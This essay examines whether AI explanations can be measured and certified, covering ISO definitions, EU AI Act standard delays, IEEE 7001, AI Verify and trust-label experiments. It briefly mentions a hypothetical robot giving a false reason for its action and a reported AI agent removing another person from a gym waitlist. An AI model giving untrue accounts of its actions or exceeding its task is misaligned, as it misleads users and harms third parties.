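The draft has a clause of about two pages on evaluating "the explainability component" of a system. An annex called "Concerns and limitations" covers the risks of explanations, with sections on over-interpretation, information overload and "excessive persuasion". The committee evidently knew that explanations can convince people too well, but it marked the annex as informative, which in ISO's language means it contains no requirements.

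The draft's definitions may matter more than its advice, since other standards often borrow them. ISO/IEC (2025) distinguish two things that an explanation can express:

- A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, on which a decision was based. For a single decision, it identifies causes that affected the system's decision process.
- A *justification* is information that is "sufficient to choose a given decision among the possible outcomes". It identifies causes relevant to the decision "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process".

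An explanation is then either one expressed in a way people can understand. A justification is enough, even if it includes nothing that the system used.

Suppose the refused applicant has changed jobs three times this year. The bank's program doesn't use employment records, but a cautious lender might well refuse someone for that reason alone. A letter that blames her job changes would therefore express a justification, so it would be an explanation under the draft's definition, although it would be unlawful in the United States. She might stay in her next job for two years, apply again and get the same refusal.

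The draft also defines a measurable quality called *behavioural accuracy*, which is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This is useful but different from explanation accuracy. If everyone the program refused happened to have changed jobs recently, and nobody it approved had, then "we refuse people who change jobs" would have perfect behavioural accuracy but still be false as an account of how the program works. The draft defines simulatability but has no term for what researchers call faithfulness.

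These definitions could be useful, because much of the research on explanations never specifies which kind it means. With a separate word for each kind, a regulator could require a rationale, and a buyer could ask a vendor which of the two its software produces. Justifications also have legitimate uses. An appeals court, for example, reviews whether a judge's stated grounds support the ruling, not what the judge was thinking. The danger is that a company could truthfully say its product provides "explanations" in the ISO sense, and customers would assume it meant rationales. ISO may have changed the wording in the final text, which it sells for 204 Swiss francs.

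The draft's definition of *transparency*, which comes from an earlier ISO standard, is even looser. A system is transparent if relevant people get appropriate information about it, such as its performance, limitations and data sources. If the European committee uses the word this way, a provider might meet much of the transparency part with a good manual, without explaining any of the system's outputs.

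### What a metric for the Act would need

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Francesco Sovrano and colleagues concluded in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability under the Proposed AI Act* (2021) that an explainability metric suited to the Act should be risk-focused, model-agnostic, goal-aware, and intelligible and accessible.

A risk-focused metric would measure whether explanations help people judge the risks a system poses to those it affects. A model-agnostic metric would work for every type of system under the Act, from a points formula to a neural network. A goal-aware metric would consider what a particular audience needs the explanation for. People should also be able to access and understand the metric, which rules out a secret score that only the vendor can calculate.

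These requirements rule out many existing metrics. A deletion test works on almost any classifier, but it gives an explanation the same score whether the reader is an engineer or a patient. Counting the reasons in a letter also ignores who the reader is. The test in which borrowers read a refusal letter and choose the change that would have got the applicant the loan meets the requirements much better. It is built around the reader's goal and works for any model the tester can run.

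But that test is useful only for refusal letters. A tester would need a different one for a teacher who uses exam-marking software, and another for a recruiter. The better a metric fits one audience's goal, the less it can serve as a single measure for the whole Act. Microsoft made a similar point to NIST about universal metrics. A standard could deal with this by specifying how to design a test rather than prescribing one. Sovrano and colleagues' requirements also don't guarantee validity.

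Neo Christopher Chung and colleagues were more pessimistic in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that even the best explanation methods often produce wrong, misleading or incomplete explanations, that no method is clearly better than the rest, and that each can fail in several ways. Yet EU laws and US policies relied on companies being able to explain their systems. Chung and colleagues expected regulation to become a "box-ticking" exercise, in which legal thresholds replace scientific standards and people feel safer than they are, unless governments dealt openly with these technical limits.

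The first half of this argument still holds up reasonably well. Methods still disagree, although tests on credit models show that some are clearly better than others for a particular purpose. The second half is a prediction about regulators and the public, which the paper supports with reasoning rather than measurements. ITI had used a similar prediction to argue for restraint, while Chung and colleagues wanted governments to specify more precisely what an explanation has to do.

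### Why the dates moved

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 with a new deadline, which was August 2025 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service and August 2026 according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The full set of standards wasn't ready by either date.

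In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked the AI committee to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that some of the committee's own members objected, warning that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

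A month later the Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which originally tied the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of the standards. Once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support existed, the rules would have applied six months later to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and twelve months later to products with built-in AI. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes how business groups responded. SME United, which represents small firms, supported the link to standards. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, preferred fixed dates, and two telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place.

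Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates for the rules to apply, 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In the amending regulation, whose text is in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers explained that they made the change because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

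Neither reason concerns whether explanations can be measured. A bank would have had the same trouble finding out which records to keep or how to manage its data. The postponement is therefore weak evidence for ITI's claim that the attributes of explanations are not quantifiable, and better evidence that standards for a new technology take longer to write than politicians expect.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how a provider organises its work, not the letters its software produces.

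### The costs of waiting and of hurrying

The delay for the listed uses is 16 months, during which banks and employers across the EU can use high-risk systems without following Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk under that chapter, so it's doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on it before December 2027. The applicant still has rights under the GDPR, but its rules on automated decisions mainly help when the system's output determines the decision, and are less useful if a loan officer really weighs the system's score against other evidence.

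Niestadt reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about the delay. Many of the NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed the need for it. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing the Act's practical problems but warned about postponing its core protections.

The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It didn't carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so there was no comparable estimate of how much the delay would harm the people these systems assess. Nobody knows, for example, how many refused applicants would have found a mistake in their files with the help of a better explanation. The official figures are therefore not enough to judge whether the delay was worth it.

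A hasty standard could do damage for longer. If the committee had rushed out a requirement that interpretation tools reach a certain score on a deletion test, providers would have tuned their tools to that test, as some developers already do. Authorities would have had to presume that those tools complied, even if they were no more accurate than before. Correcting the mistake might have taken years, because European standards take six years to develop on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even under the reforms the Commission proposed in October 2026, the target is four years.

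However, the EU could have avoided a hasty standard without delaying the duties, because the Act doesn't make them depend on standards. The US duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons already applies without an official test. That is a serious weakness, but applicants are better off with the duty than without it. The main argument against doing the same in Europe is cost. Without a standard, every provider has to work out for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. The Commission originally estimated that compliance would cost each company at most €10,000, and it has since acknowledged that some costs could be higher.

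A standard for explanations can also be useful without a pass mark. It could require a provider to name the audience, state whether its explanations are rationales or justifications, and publish how it tested them and what it found, including cases in which the system was wrong. A bank comparing vendors would learn a lot from that, and the committee could write such a standard without first settling which metric is best. It could add a pass mark once there were enough results to base one on. Providers could still choose flattering tests, as they can now, but they would have to disclose how they tested.

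It is also unclear whether the extra time will be enough. EN 18286 went out for public comment in late 2025 and reached the Official Journal about a year later. If the transparency draft comes out in January 2027 and moves at the same speed, it will become a harmonised standard around the end of 2027, just after the duties start. European banks would then have to make their programs' outputs interpretable without the standard, even though the postponement was supposed to give them time to use it. As a fallback, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity, but it would then have to decide for itself whether to include a test of explanations.

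## Schemes that already grade or test transparency

Some organisations have begun assessing transparency, or are preparing to, although there is no agreement on how to measure explanations. The engineers' association IEEE has a standard that grades transparency, Singapore offers companies a testing kit, and researchers in Switzerland are developing a certification scheme. All three are workable largely because they check something easier than whether an explanation is accurate or understood.

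### A robot with a "why" button

IEEE (2022) published IEEE 7001-2021, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in March 2022. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the thinking behind the draft, which covers chatbots and loan recommendation software as well as robots. An assessor gives a system a separate level, from 0 to 5, for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In the draft, these are the levels for people who use a robot:

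| Level | What the robot must come with |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how it will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains its previous action |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function |
| 5 | Not defined |

IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the final standard as having five levels for every audience, so IEEE presumably filled the gap at the top of the scale.

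The assessor only has to determine whether the required feature is "demonstrably present or it is not". Two assessors should rarely disagree about whether a robot has a manual or a "why" function, so the grades are probably much more reliable than deletion scores or faithfulness rates. But no level in the table specifies how often the explanations must be right. Suppose a care robot stops in a doorway because it has mistaken a rug for a step. Its owner presses the button to ask why, and it replies that it stopped to keep her company. An assessor who didn't know about the rug would probably still give the robot level 3, because it has a "why" function.

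Strictly, this robot should fail, because the draft defines transparency as a transfer of "honest" information, and Winfield and colleagues write that false or deceptive information can't comply. But the user levels include no procedure for catching a false explanation. This mattered less in 2021, when levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics and a developer would have had to build the function with some care. Today a developer could connect the button to a language model that fluently answers any question, whether or not it has access to the robot's controls.

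Level 4 would be easier to check for accuracy. A tester can ask the robot what it would do if somebody fell, then stage a fall. At the invented bank, the refused applicant could ask what would happen if she paid down her credit cards, and the tester could check the answer by running the program. IEEE could add such a check to level 4 without solving any of the hard problems of faithfulness.

The levels for accident investigators are also more informative, because they are cumulative and start from recordings. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of what the robot sensed, what commands it received and how it moved. Level 4 adds the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. If the logged reason for stopping is an obstacle but the sensors recorded an empty floor, the investigator has grounds to doubt that reason.

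Winfield and colleagues recognized many of these difficulties. They found it hard to decide how to measure compliance without knowing why an audience wanted transparency, and they worried that explanations could make people overconfident in a system. They still saw value in an honest assessment that exposes gaps. I think they are right, because a robot needs some way to explain itself before its explanations can be accurate.

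The standard is for designers and operators to use during development, so the assessor may well work for the company that built the robot. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so a robot that comes with only a manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore call it "misleading" to say only that a system complies, and want companies to report the level for every audience. Their example is a fictional robot teddy bear that reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for the other three groups. A parent could learn from these levels that the bear can't explain why it did something, which an accurate "IEEE 7001 compliant" label wouldn't show.

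*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) separates the ability to produce an explanation from the explanation's correctness. It proposes that information should count as an explanation only if it is "provably correct" and measurably helps someone understand. This would close the loophole in level 3, but it requires a provably correct model of the system. Engineers might have one for a smart coffee machine, the paper's running example, but nobody has one for a large neural network.

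### AI Verify's explainability test

Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*. It is a voluntary framework covering 11 principles, including transparency and explainability. A company answers a checklist about its processes with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and keeps documents as evidence. It also runs software that tests its model for fairness, explainability and robustness. The company can do the assessment itself or leave it to an independent party, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023).

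AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the results for an imaginary company's credit-risk model. The explainability test calculates Shapley values for the model's predictions and draws a bar for each feature. The usual formula for the length of such a bar is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j^{(i)}\right|$$

where $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is feature $j$'s share in prediction $i$, and $n$ is the number of predictions. For the invented bank, suppose again that one in ten applicants has overdue payments, one in ten has many inquiries, and half have a short history together with heavy borrowing. With the original reference applicant, who has none of these marks, the bars would be:

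| Feature | Bar for all applicants | Share for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 1 | 2 |
| Heavy borrowing | 1 | 2 |
| Overdue payments | 0.3 | 3 |
| Many recent inquiries | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The two features with the longest bars contributed least to her refusal, so a chart of the whole model is a poor guide to why the bank refused her. The formula also leaves out whether a feature counted for or against people.

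AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists two other explainability methods in the software. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when one feature is set to the same value for everyone. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the output over small intervals of a feature. All three methods produce explanations, but the "explainability test" has no step that checks whether an explanation is accurate or whether anyone understands it. A team at the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) also points out in *AI Verify technical tests* that the outcome depends on how a developer chose to implement the test.

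There is no pass mark either. The sample report counts three technical tests out of three as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished. In the robustness test, the imaginary model was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and 26% of the time after the software altered the data. The explainability chart lists race and gender among the model's eight features, but the text beneath it doesn't comment on them. The text only suggests the company consider sharing the features with its stakeholders, or grouping them into broader categories if they are confidential. The fairness test covers only gender, the one sensitive feature selected for it.

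The report's only process check for explainability is whether the company prefers models that are readable or can explain their decisions. The imaginary company answered "no" and gave no reason, although the model's file name identifies it as a logistic regression, a readable kind of model. The answers are only samples, but they illustrate how the result of a check on a company's habits can fail to match the product being tested.

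The foundation makes fairly modest claims about what a result establishes. The primer describes the toolkit as verifying a system's "claimed performance", and the sample report says companies can use the output to show that they have implemented responsible AI. The current framework document, *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, warns that it may not be possible to explain how an opaque model reached a particular output, and suggests that companies may then need other measures, such as accountability and clear communication. A company could therefore complete the checklist and still be unable to explain a particular output.

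According to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, companies can also choose what appears in a report by designing it page by page, and their choices determine which tests and checks they need. Ready-made templates limit this choice, and the foundation doesn't recognise a report as an AI Verify report if someone has modified it or departed from the framework.

### From chatbots to accredited testers

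The foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, but the feature test still applies only to traditional AI. For a chatbot, the explainability principle requires only one check, of the company's documents. A company that chooses a less explainable model should record its rationale, the risks and the trade-offs, and apply techniques such as changing prompts or making word clouds. The framework gives "foundation models with open weights" as an example of models that can better explain their output. Open weights let researchers look inside a model, but they don't make its explanations more accurate.

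The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now lists 15 checks on transparency, up from 8 in the sample report, but still only one on explainability. One transparency check covers telling people which factors led to a decision, for example "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." The company needs evidence that it sent such messages, but not that the purchase was the real reason. Another check comes closer to measuring understanding, because it suggests interviews, questionnaires and observation to find out what people wrongly assume about AI-generated content. The foundation could ask for the same kind of evidence about explanations.

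*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore added a testing kit for applications built on language models in January 2026 and one for AI agents in October. The second kit is a promising change because testers examine logs of which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. The head of the government agency behind the kit mentioned an agent that removed another person from the waitlist for a gym class it was supposed to book. A log could reveal the removal regardless of how the agent explained its actions, though it might not show why the agent did it.

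The foundation has also begun to accredit outside testers, which helps with the problem of companies testing their own systems. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the first five firms received accreditation in October, for one year and for specific kinds of testing. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* promises that users will have "greater confidence" in AI that these firms have tested, but accreditation assesses only the tester. The explainability test still produces a bar chart with no pass mark, even when a competent firm runs it.

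### From a legal requirement to a heatmap

Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (2024), tried to be more concrete. They complained that existing certification programmes describe processes in detail but are vague about technical methods. They analysed 38 documents on regulations and standards, and their scheme had more than 230 objectives and about 250 ways to comply with them. They demonstrated part of it on a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions:

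| Objective | How to comply | Skin-lesion example |
|---|---|---|
| Define the stakeholders | Consider everyone relevant and document the choice | Physicians and the developer |
| Define transparency criteria | Document what explanations must cover and in what depth | Single predictions for both, the whole model for the developer |
| Define transparency methods | Choose suitable methods and justify them | SHAP and activation maps |
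| Define uncertainty metrics | Choose suitable metrics and justify them | Calibration error and Brier score |

The first three rows trace transparency from the EU's AI Act to a technical method. They end by naming two tools for producing explanations, but give no metric for the quality of those explanations. The last row covers reliability, for which the researchers reported calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It was 0.10 when they added mild noise to the photographs and 0.21 with stronger noise and changes in brightness. They reported no comparable figure for the heatmaps.

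Their evidence for the SHAP heatmap is a picture of one melanoma, in which the highlighted areas "seem to support" doctors' rules of thumb about shape and colour. This shows that the heatmap is plausible, but not that it is accurate. They also call SHAP fairly intuitive for lay people but report no test of this. Their case for activation maps is better because they made maps for both a properly trained model and a badly configured one, and the differences between the maps could help a developer find a fault.

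A developer could meet the three transparency objectives in the table by choosing a poor method and justifying it well. The stakeholders don't include patients, although the decisions affect them most. Denzel and colleagues acknowledge that research on metrics for explanations "is still lacking". They present the scheme as unfinished, so they could still add an objective that requires a result, such as how often physicians catch the classifier's mistakes with and without the heatmap. For now, developers can use the scheme to organise evidence for the AI Act, but it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

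### What 15 experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on AI explanations and certification who might have to use such schemes. The interviews took place between January and March 2024, and the experts were all from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Almost all agreed that explainability is not truly measurable and won't be, or that measuring it would at least require user studies.

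Only the first half of that answer supports ITI, because a user study is also a way of measuring. The experts also complained that certification lacked clear requirements, and asked for specific metrics. Some were probably more sceptical of today's metrics than of measurement itself.

They weren't dismissive of explanation methods either. The study gives each expert's view of how much these methods will affect certification:

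| Expected impact | Experts |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

Most called the methods a "helpful asset", and several had used them successfully. Explanations revealed errors in an image program in one project and bias in a text program in another. Other projects failed because the explanations were too complex for their users. A tool can be useful for finding faults even if a search that finds none proves little. *ISO 21448*, a standard for road vehicles that Fresz and colleagues cite, similarly recommends that developers analyse whether the software bases its decisions on relevant data. Developers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion.

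Two of the experts raised a more basic problem, which is that a manufacturer using explanation software can submit false evidence without knowing it. Certifiers normally check whether the evidence meets the standard and assume that it is correct. Suppose a lender runs LIME on a complex credit model, finds no sign that the model uses postcodes, and files the result. If LIME missed the postcodes, the paperwork would still be in order even though its conclusion was wrong. Either the lender has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier has to learn enough about explanation methods to check how the lender produced it. The same problem affects AI Verify's bar chart and the Swiss scheme's heatmap.

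These are the opinions of experts whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks. Fresz and colleagues think more interviews with similar people would have changed little, because the opinions converged. But people in the same networks may agree partly because they talk to one another.

### Certifying the organisation instead

*AI Certification*, a later paper by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, concludes that certification will mainly rely on analysing the processes by which companies create AI systems. The leading example is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A certifier examines how an organisation governs its development and use of AI, such as who is responsible for a system and how it deals with risks, so the certifier doesn't have to decide whether deletion or insertion is the better test of a heatmap.

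This approach has advantages. If the invented bank retrains its program every month, a product certificate from January will describe a program that the bank no longer uses by February. A certificate for its processes can remain accurate as long as the bank follows them. Good processes can also lead to better explanations. If the bank's rules require it to test every new letter on 200 borrowers and fix any that mislead them, an auditor who confirms that the bank follows these rules has provided useful evidence about the letters.

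But the value of the evidence depends on the rules. If the bank instead asks applicants every quarter how satisfied they are with its letters, it could follow its procedure perfectly and never notice that the letters leave out the credit cards. An auditor could still correctly confirm that the bank ran its surveys and reviewed the results.

Certifying processes doesn't solve the timing problem either. The UK government considered certification as one way to vouch for firms that offer AI assurance. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* gives as one drawback that standards for assurance processes are difficult to set in such a young market and might prove too static. This is similar to ITI's worry about certifying prematurely, but it concerns the assessors' work rather than the qualities of explanations.

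An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its work, but a buyer could easily mistake it for an assessment of the product, partly because the people who promote the standard encourage the idea. UKAS, the British body that accredits certifiers, describes the standard as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice. "Ensuring" is too strong, though an organisation that follows the standard may be more likely to build such systems.

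In a press release, Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore company that sells software for tracking carbon emissions, describes its certification in broader terms than the certifier does. The certifier's representative said that the company "has established an AI governance framework aligned with international standards". In the headline, the company says that the certification is "Advancing Trustworthy AI", and its chief operating officer calls it "our promise to you" that the AI behind the company's products "is governed properly, without compromise". Neither the company nor the certifier claims in these statements that anyone tested the software's explanations, but a customer who reads only the headline might assume that someone did. To find out, the customer would have to ask which tests the company's procedures require and what the latest results were.

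## What certificates do to buyers' confidence

ITI's warning about misplaced confidence comes true only if a certificate makes people trust a product more and the test behind it is a poor indicator of the quality it is meant to measure.

### How much a pass is worth

Imagine 100 AI products, of which 30 give accurate explanations. A certifier's test passes 80% of the accurate products and 60% of the others:

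| Explanations | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Inaccurate | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 products that pass, 24 give accurate explanations, or about 36%. A buyer who picked at random from all the products would have a 30% chance of getting one that does, so the certificate raises the chance by only about six percentage points. A buyer who assumes that every certified product gives accurate explanations will be wrong about almost two-thirds of them.

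The general formula is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{accurate})\,P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses this rule to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if good products get it more often than bad ones. The size of the increase depends heavily on the difference between the two pass rates. If the test passed only 10% of the inaccurate products, 77% of the certified products (24 of 31) would be accurate.

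The certificate can also lose its value over time. A company whose product fails can make the product's explanations more accurate, or find out what raises the test score and adjust the product accordingly. The second is often cheaper. If enough companies do it, 80% of the inaccurate products will pass too, with explanations no more accurate than before. Then 24 accurate and 56 inaccurate products have certificates, and a certified product has a 30% chance of being accurate, the same as a product picked at random.

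This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At first the test had some value because accurate explanations tended to do better on it. Once a pass helped sell products, the scores also reflected how hard each company had tried to pass. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team that tries several versions of its heatmap software and keeps the one with the best deletion score may believe it has improved the product.

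### Experiments with AI labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland about AI in one high-stakes situation, such as a loan decision, and one low-stakes situation, such as music recommendations. Participants rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. These are the average ratings out of 100:

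| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The study had no control group that rated the AI a second time without a label. People who read about a label and then rate the same AI again can easily guess what the researchers expect, so the true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

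In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust did increase among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, solved the control-group problem by randomly deciding who saw a label. Their first two experiments used people recruited mostly through social media, who imagined applying for a job through a fictional program called MyJob. The third used a sample of people in the UK chosen to represent the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and added programs for university admissions, music and television series. The table shows how much a label raised people's trust in the program's competence and reliability, on a seven-point scale:

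| Participants | Label | Increase in trust |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Simple | 1.0 |
| 232 | Simple | 2.1 |
| 232 | With a list of seven principles | 2.6 |
| 846 | With a list of seven principles | 0.8 |

The last result is probably the best guide to how the general public would react. In all three experiments, labels also made people more willing to use the programs. A different worry is that people in the second experiment trusted the label more when it listed the principles, including transparency, although the list gave no evidence of how anyone had tested for them. A certifier could therefore increase trust by listing a principle without testing for it.

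Labels can also affect products that don't have them. De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled program less if they had also seen a labelled one. However, the researchers told participants that the unlabelled program had no certificate, which an advertisement would be unlikely to mention. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels graded like traffic lights. Better grades increased trust and how much people thought the products were worth. But people rated products without a label about as highly as products with the middle grade, so if labels are voluntary, the maker of a poor product may do better by not applying for one.

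All these products were imaginary, so the experiments can't establish whether the extra trust was misplaced. To find that out, researchers also have to vary how good the product is. A 2026 experiment did this with 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, reports that a certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 before people used the system, and slightly reduced their vigilance. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been. Unreliable systems disappointed people more if they had a certificate, but the certificate also made people more likely to follow these systems' advice when it was correct.

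Experience seems to have corrected the misplaced trust in that experiment, but misplaced trust in explanations could last much longer than misplaced trust in answers, because experience would do much less to correct it. Someone who uses a program to identify bacteria may find out that its answers are wrong, but the refused loan applicant gets one letter and never sees the program. Even the bank could use explanation software for years without learning that it names the wrong reasons.

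OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?* compared explanations and seals directly in another experiment, in which 436 people used an AI that recommended breakfasts. Those who got explanations scored 8.50 out of 11 on a test of how the system worked, 0.62 more than people who got neither an explanation nor a seal, but they did not trust the system significantly more. A seal alone had no effect on trust either. The seal was new and the decision was only about breakfast, so a well-known certificate for a medical program might have a larger effect.

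### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from an organisation that was supposed to have checked their privacy practices. Edelman compared websites with and without these seals, using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail they sent, and installed their downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

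| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known of these organisations, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe sites still did worse when Edelman accounted for popularity, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is weaker. It had only three untrustworthy sites, its advantage was not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or forms it did slightly worse than the others, though this wasn't significant either.

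A certificate can be worse than useless because companies choose whether to apply, a problem economists call adverse selection. In the example of 100 products, every company applied. Suppose instead that half of the companies with accurate explanations don't apply, perhaps because their customers already trust them, but all the others do. If the test still passes 80% of the accurate products submitted and 60% of the inaccurate ones, it certifies 12 accurate and 42 inaccurate products. Only 22% of certified products are then accurate, compared with 39% of uncertified ones, so a sensible buyer should avoid certified products.

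TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, arguing that its own process was rigorous because 12% of applicants failed and every successful applicant had to make changes first. But an overall failure rate doesn't show whether the right applicants failed. The test in the first table, for example, is a poor guide even though it fails 34% of products.

A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested how much email a site sent and whether its downloads contained spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. Edelman, who disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users don't know these rules and take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. I think both points are right. A site could meet every requirement of the seal and still be one its visitors would have wanted to avoid.

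Edelman suggests that websites can keep paying for a worthless seal for years if users are slow to learn to ignore it, because early members give the seal a good reputation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. Edelman had to assume that sites had behaved in the past as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict, because it earned a fee if it certified a site and nothing if it refused. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

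In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck certified companies every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. According to Edelman, the FTC had recommended private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. So the seals may have done harm beyond misleading users, if lawmakers relied on them instead of passing stricter rules.

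The comparison with AI certificates is strongest on incentives. A company that certifies explanations will probably also get its money from the companies it certifies, and those with the worst products may be the most eager to apply. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because nobody can count inaccurate explanations in real products as directly as SiteAdvisor counted junk mail. TRUSTe could have counted junk mail too, so a stricter organisation could have offered a better seal. Without such a count, it is harder to design a good certificate or expose a bad one. However, a bank or hospital that buys AI can ask for test results and hire experts, which an ordinary visitor to a website can't.

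No study seems to have measured harm from a certificate of explainability. Chung and colleagues predicted a false sense of security but did not test for one. The evidence for ITI's warning comes from general AI labels, which often increase trust, and from privacy seals, which show that a certificate can stay in use for years without being a good guide. The same problems are reasonable to expect with certificates for explanations, but nobody knows how common or serious they would be.

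### The case for certifying early

Buyers need help now because they usually can't inspect an AI system themselves. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security as reasons to limit outsiders' access, and that developers may be tempted to overstate how well their systems work. Without a certificate, many buyers would have little to rely on except the seller's claims. Even the weak test in the first table is better than nothing if buyers understand how weak it is, because a product that passes has a 36% chance of giving accurate explanations, compared with 18% for one that fails.

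Using several weak tests could help more. If a product had to pass three tests with pass rates of 80% and 60%, and the tests' errors were independent, about half of the certified products would be accurate. Real tests probably share some errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

There is also some experimental evidence that incomplete information helps buyers. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. In each round, they could decide alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they learned little over ten rounds.

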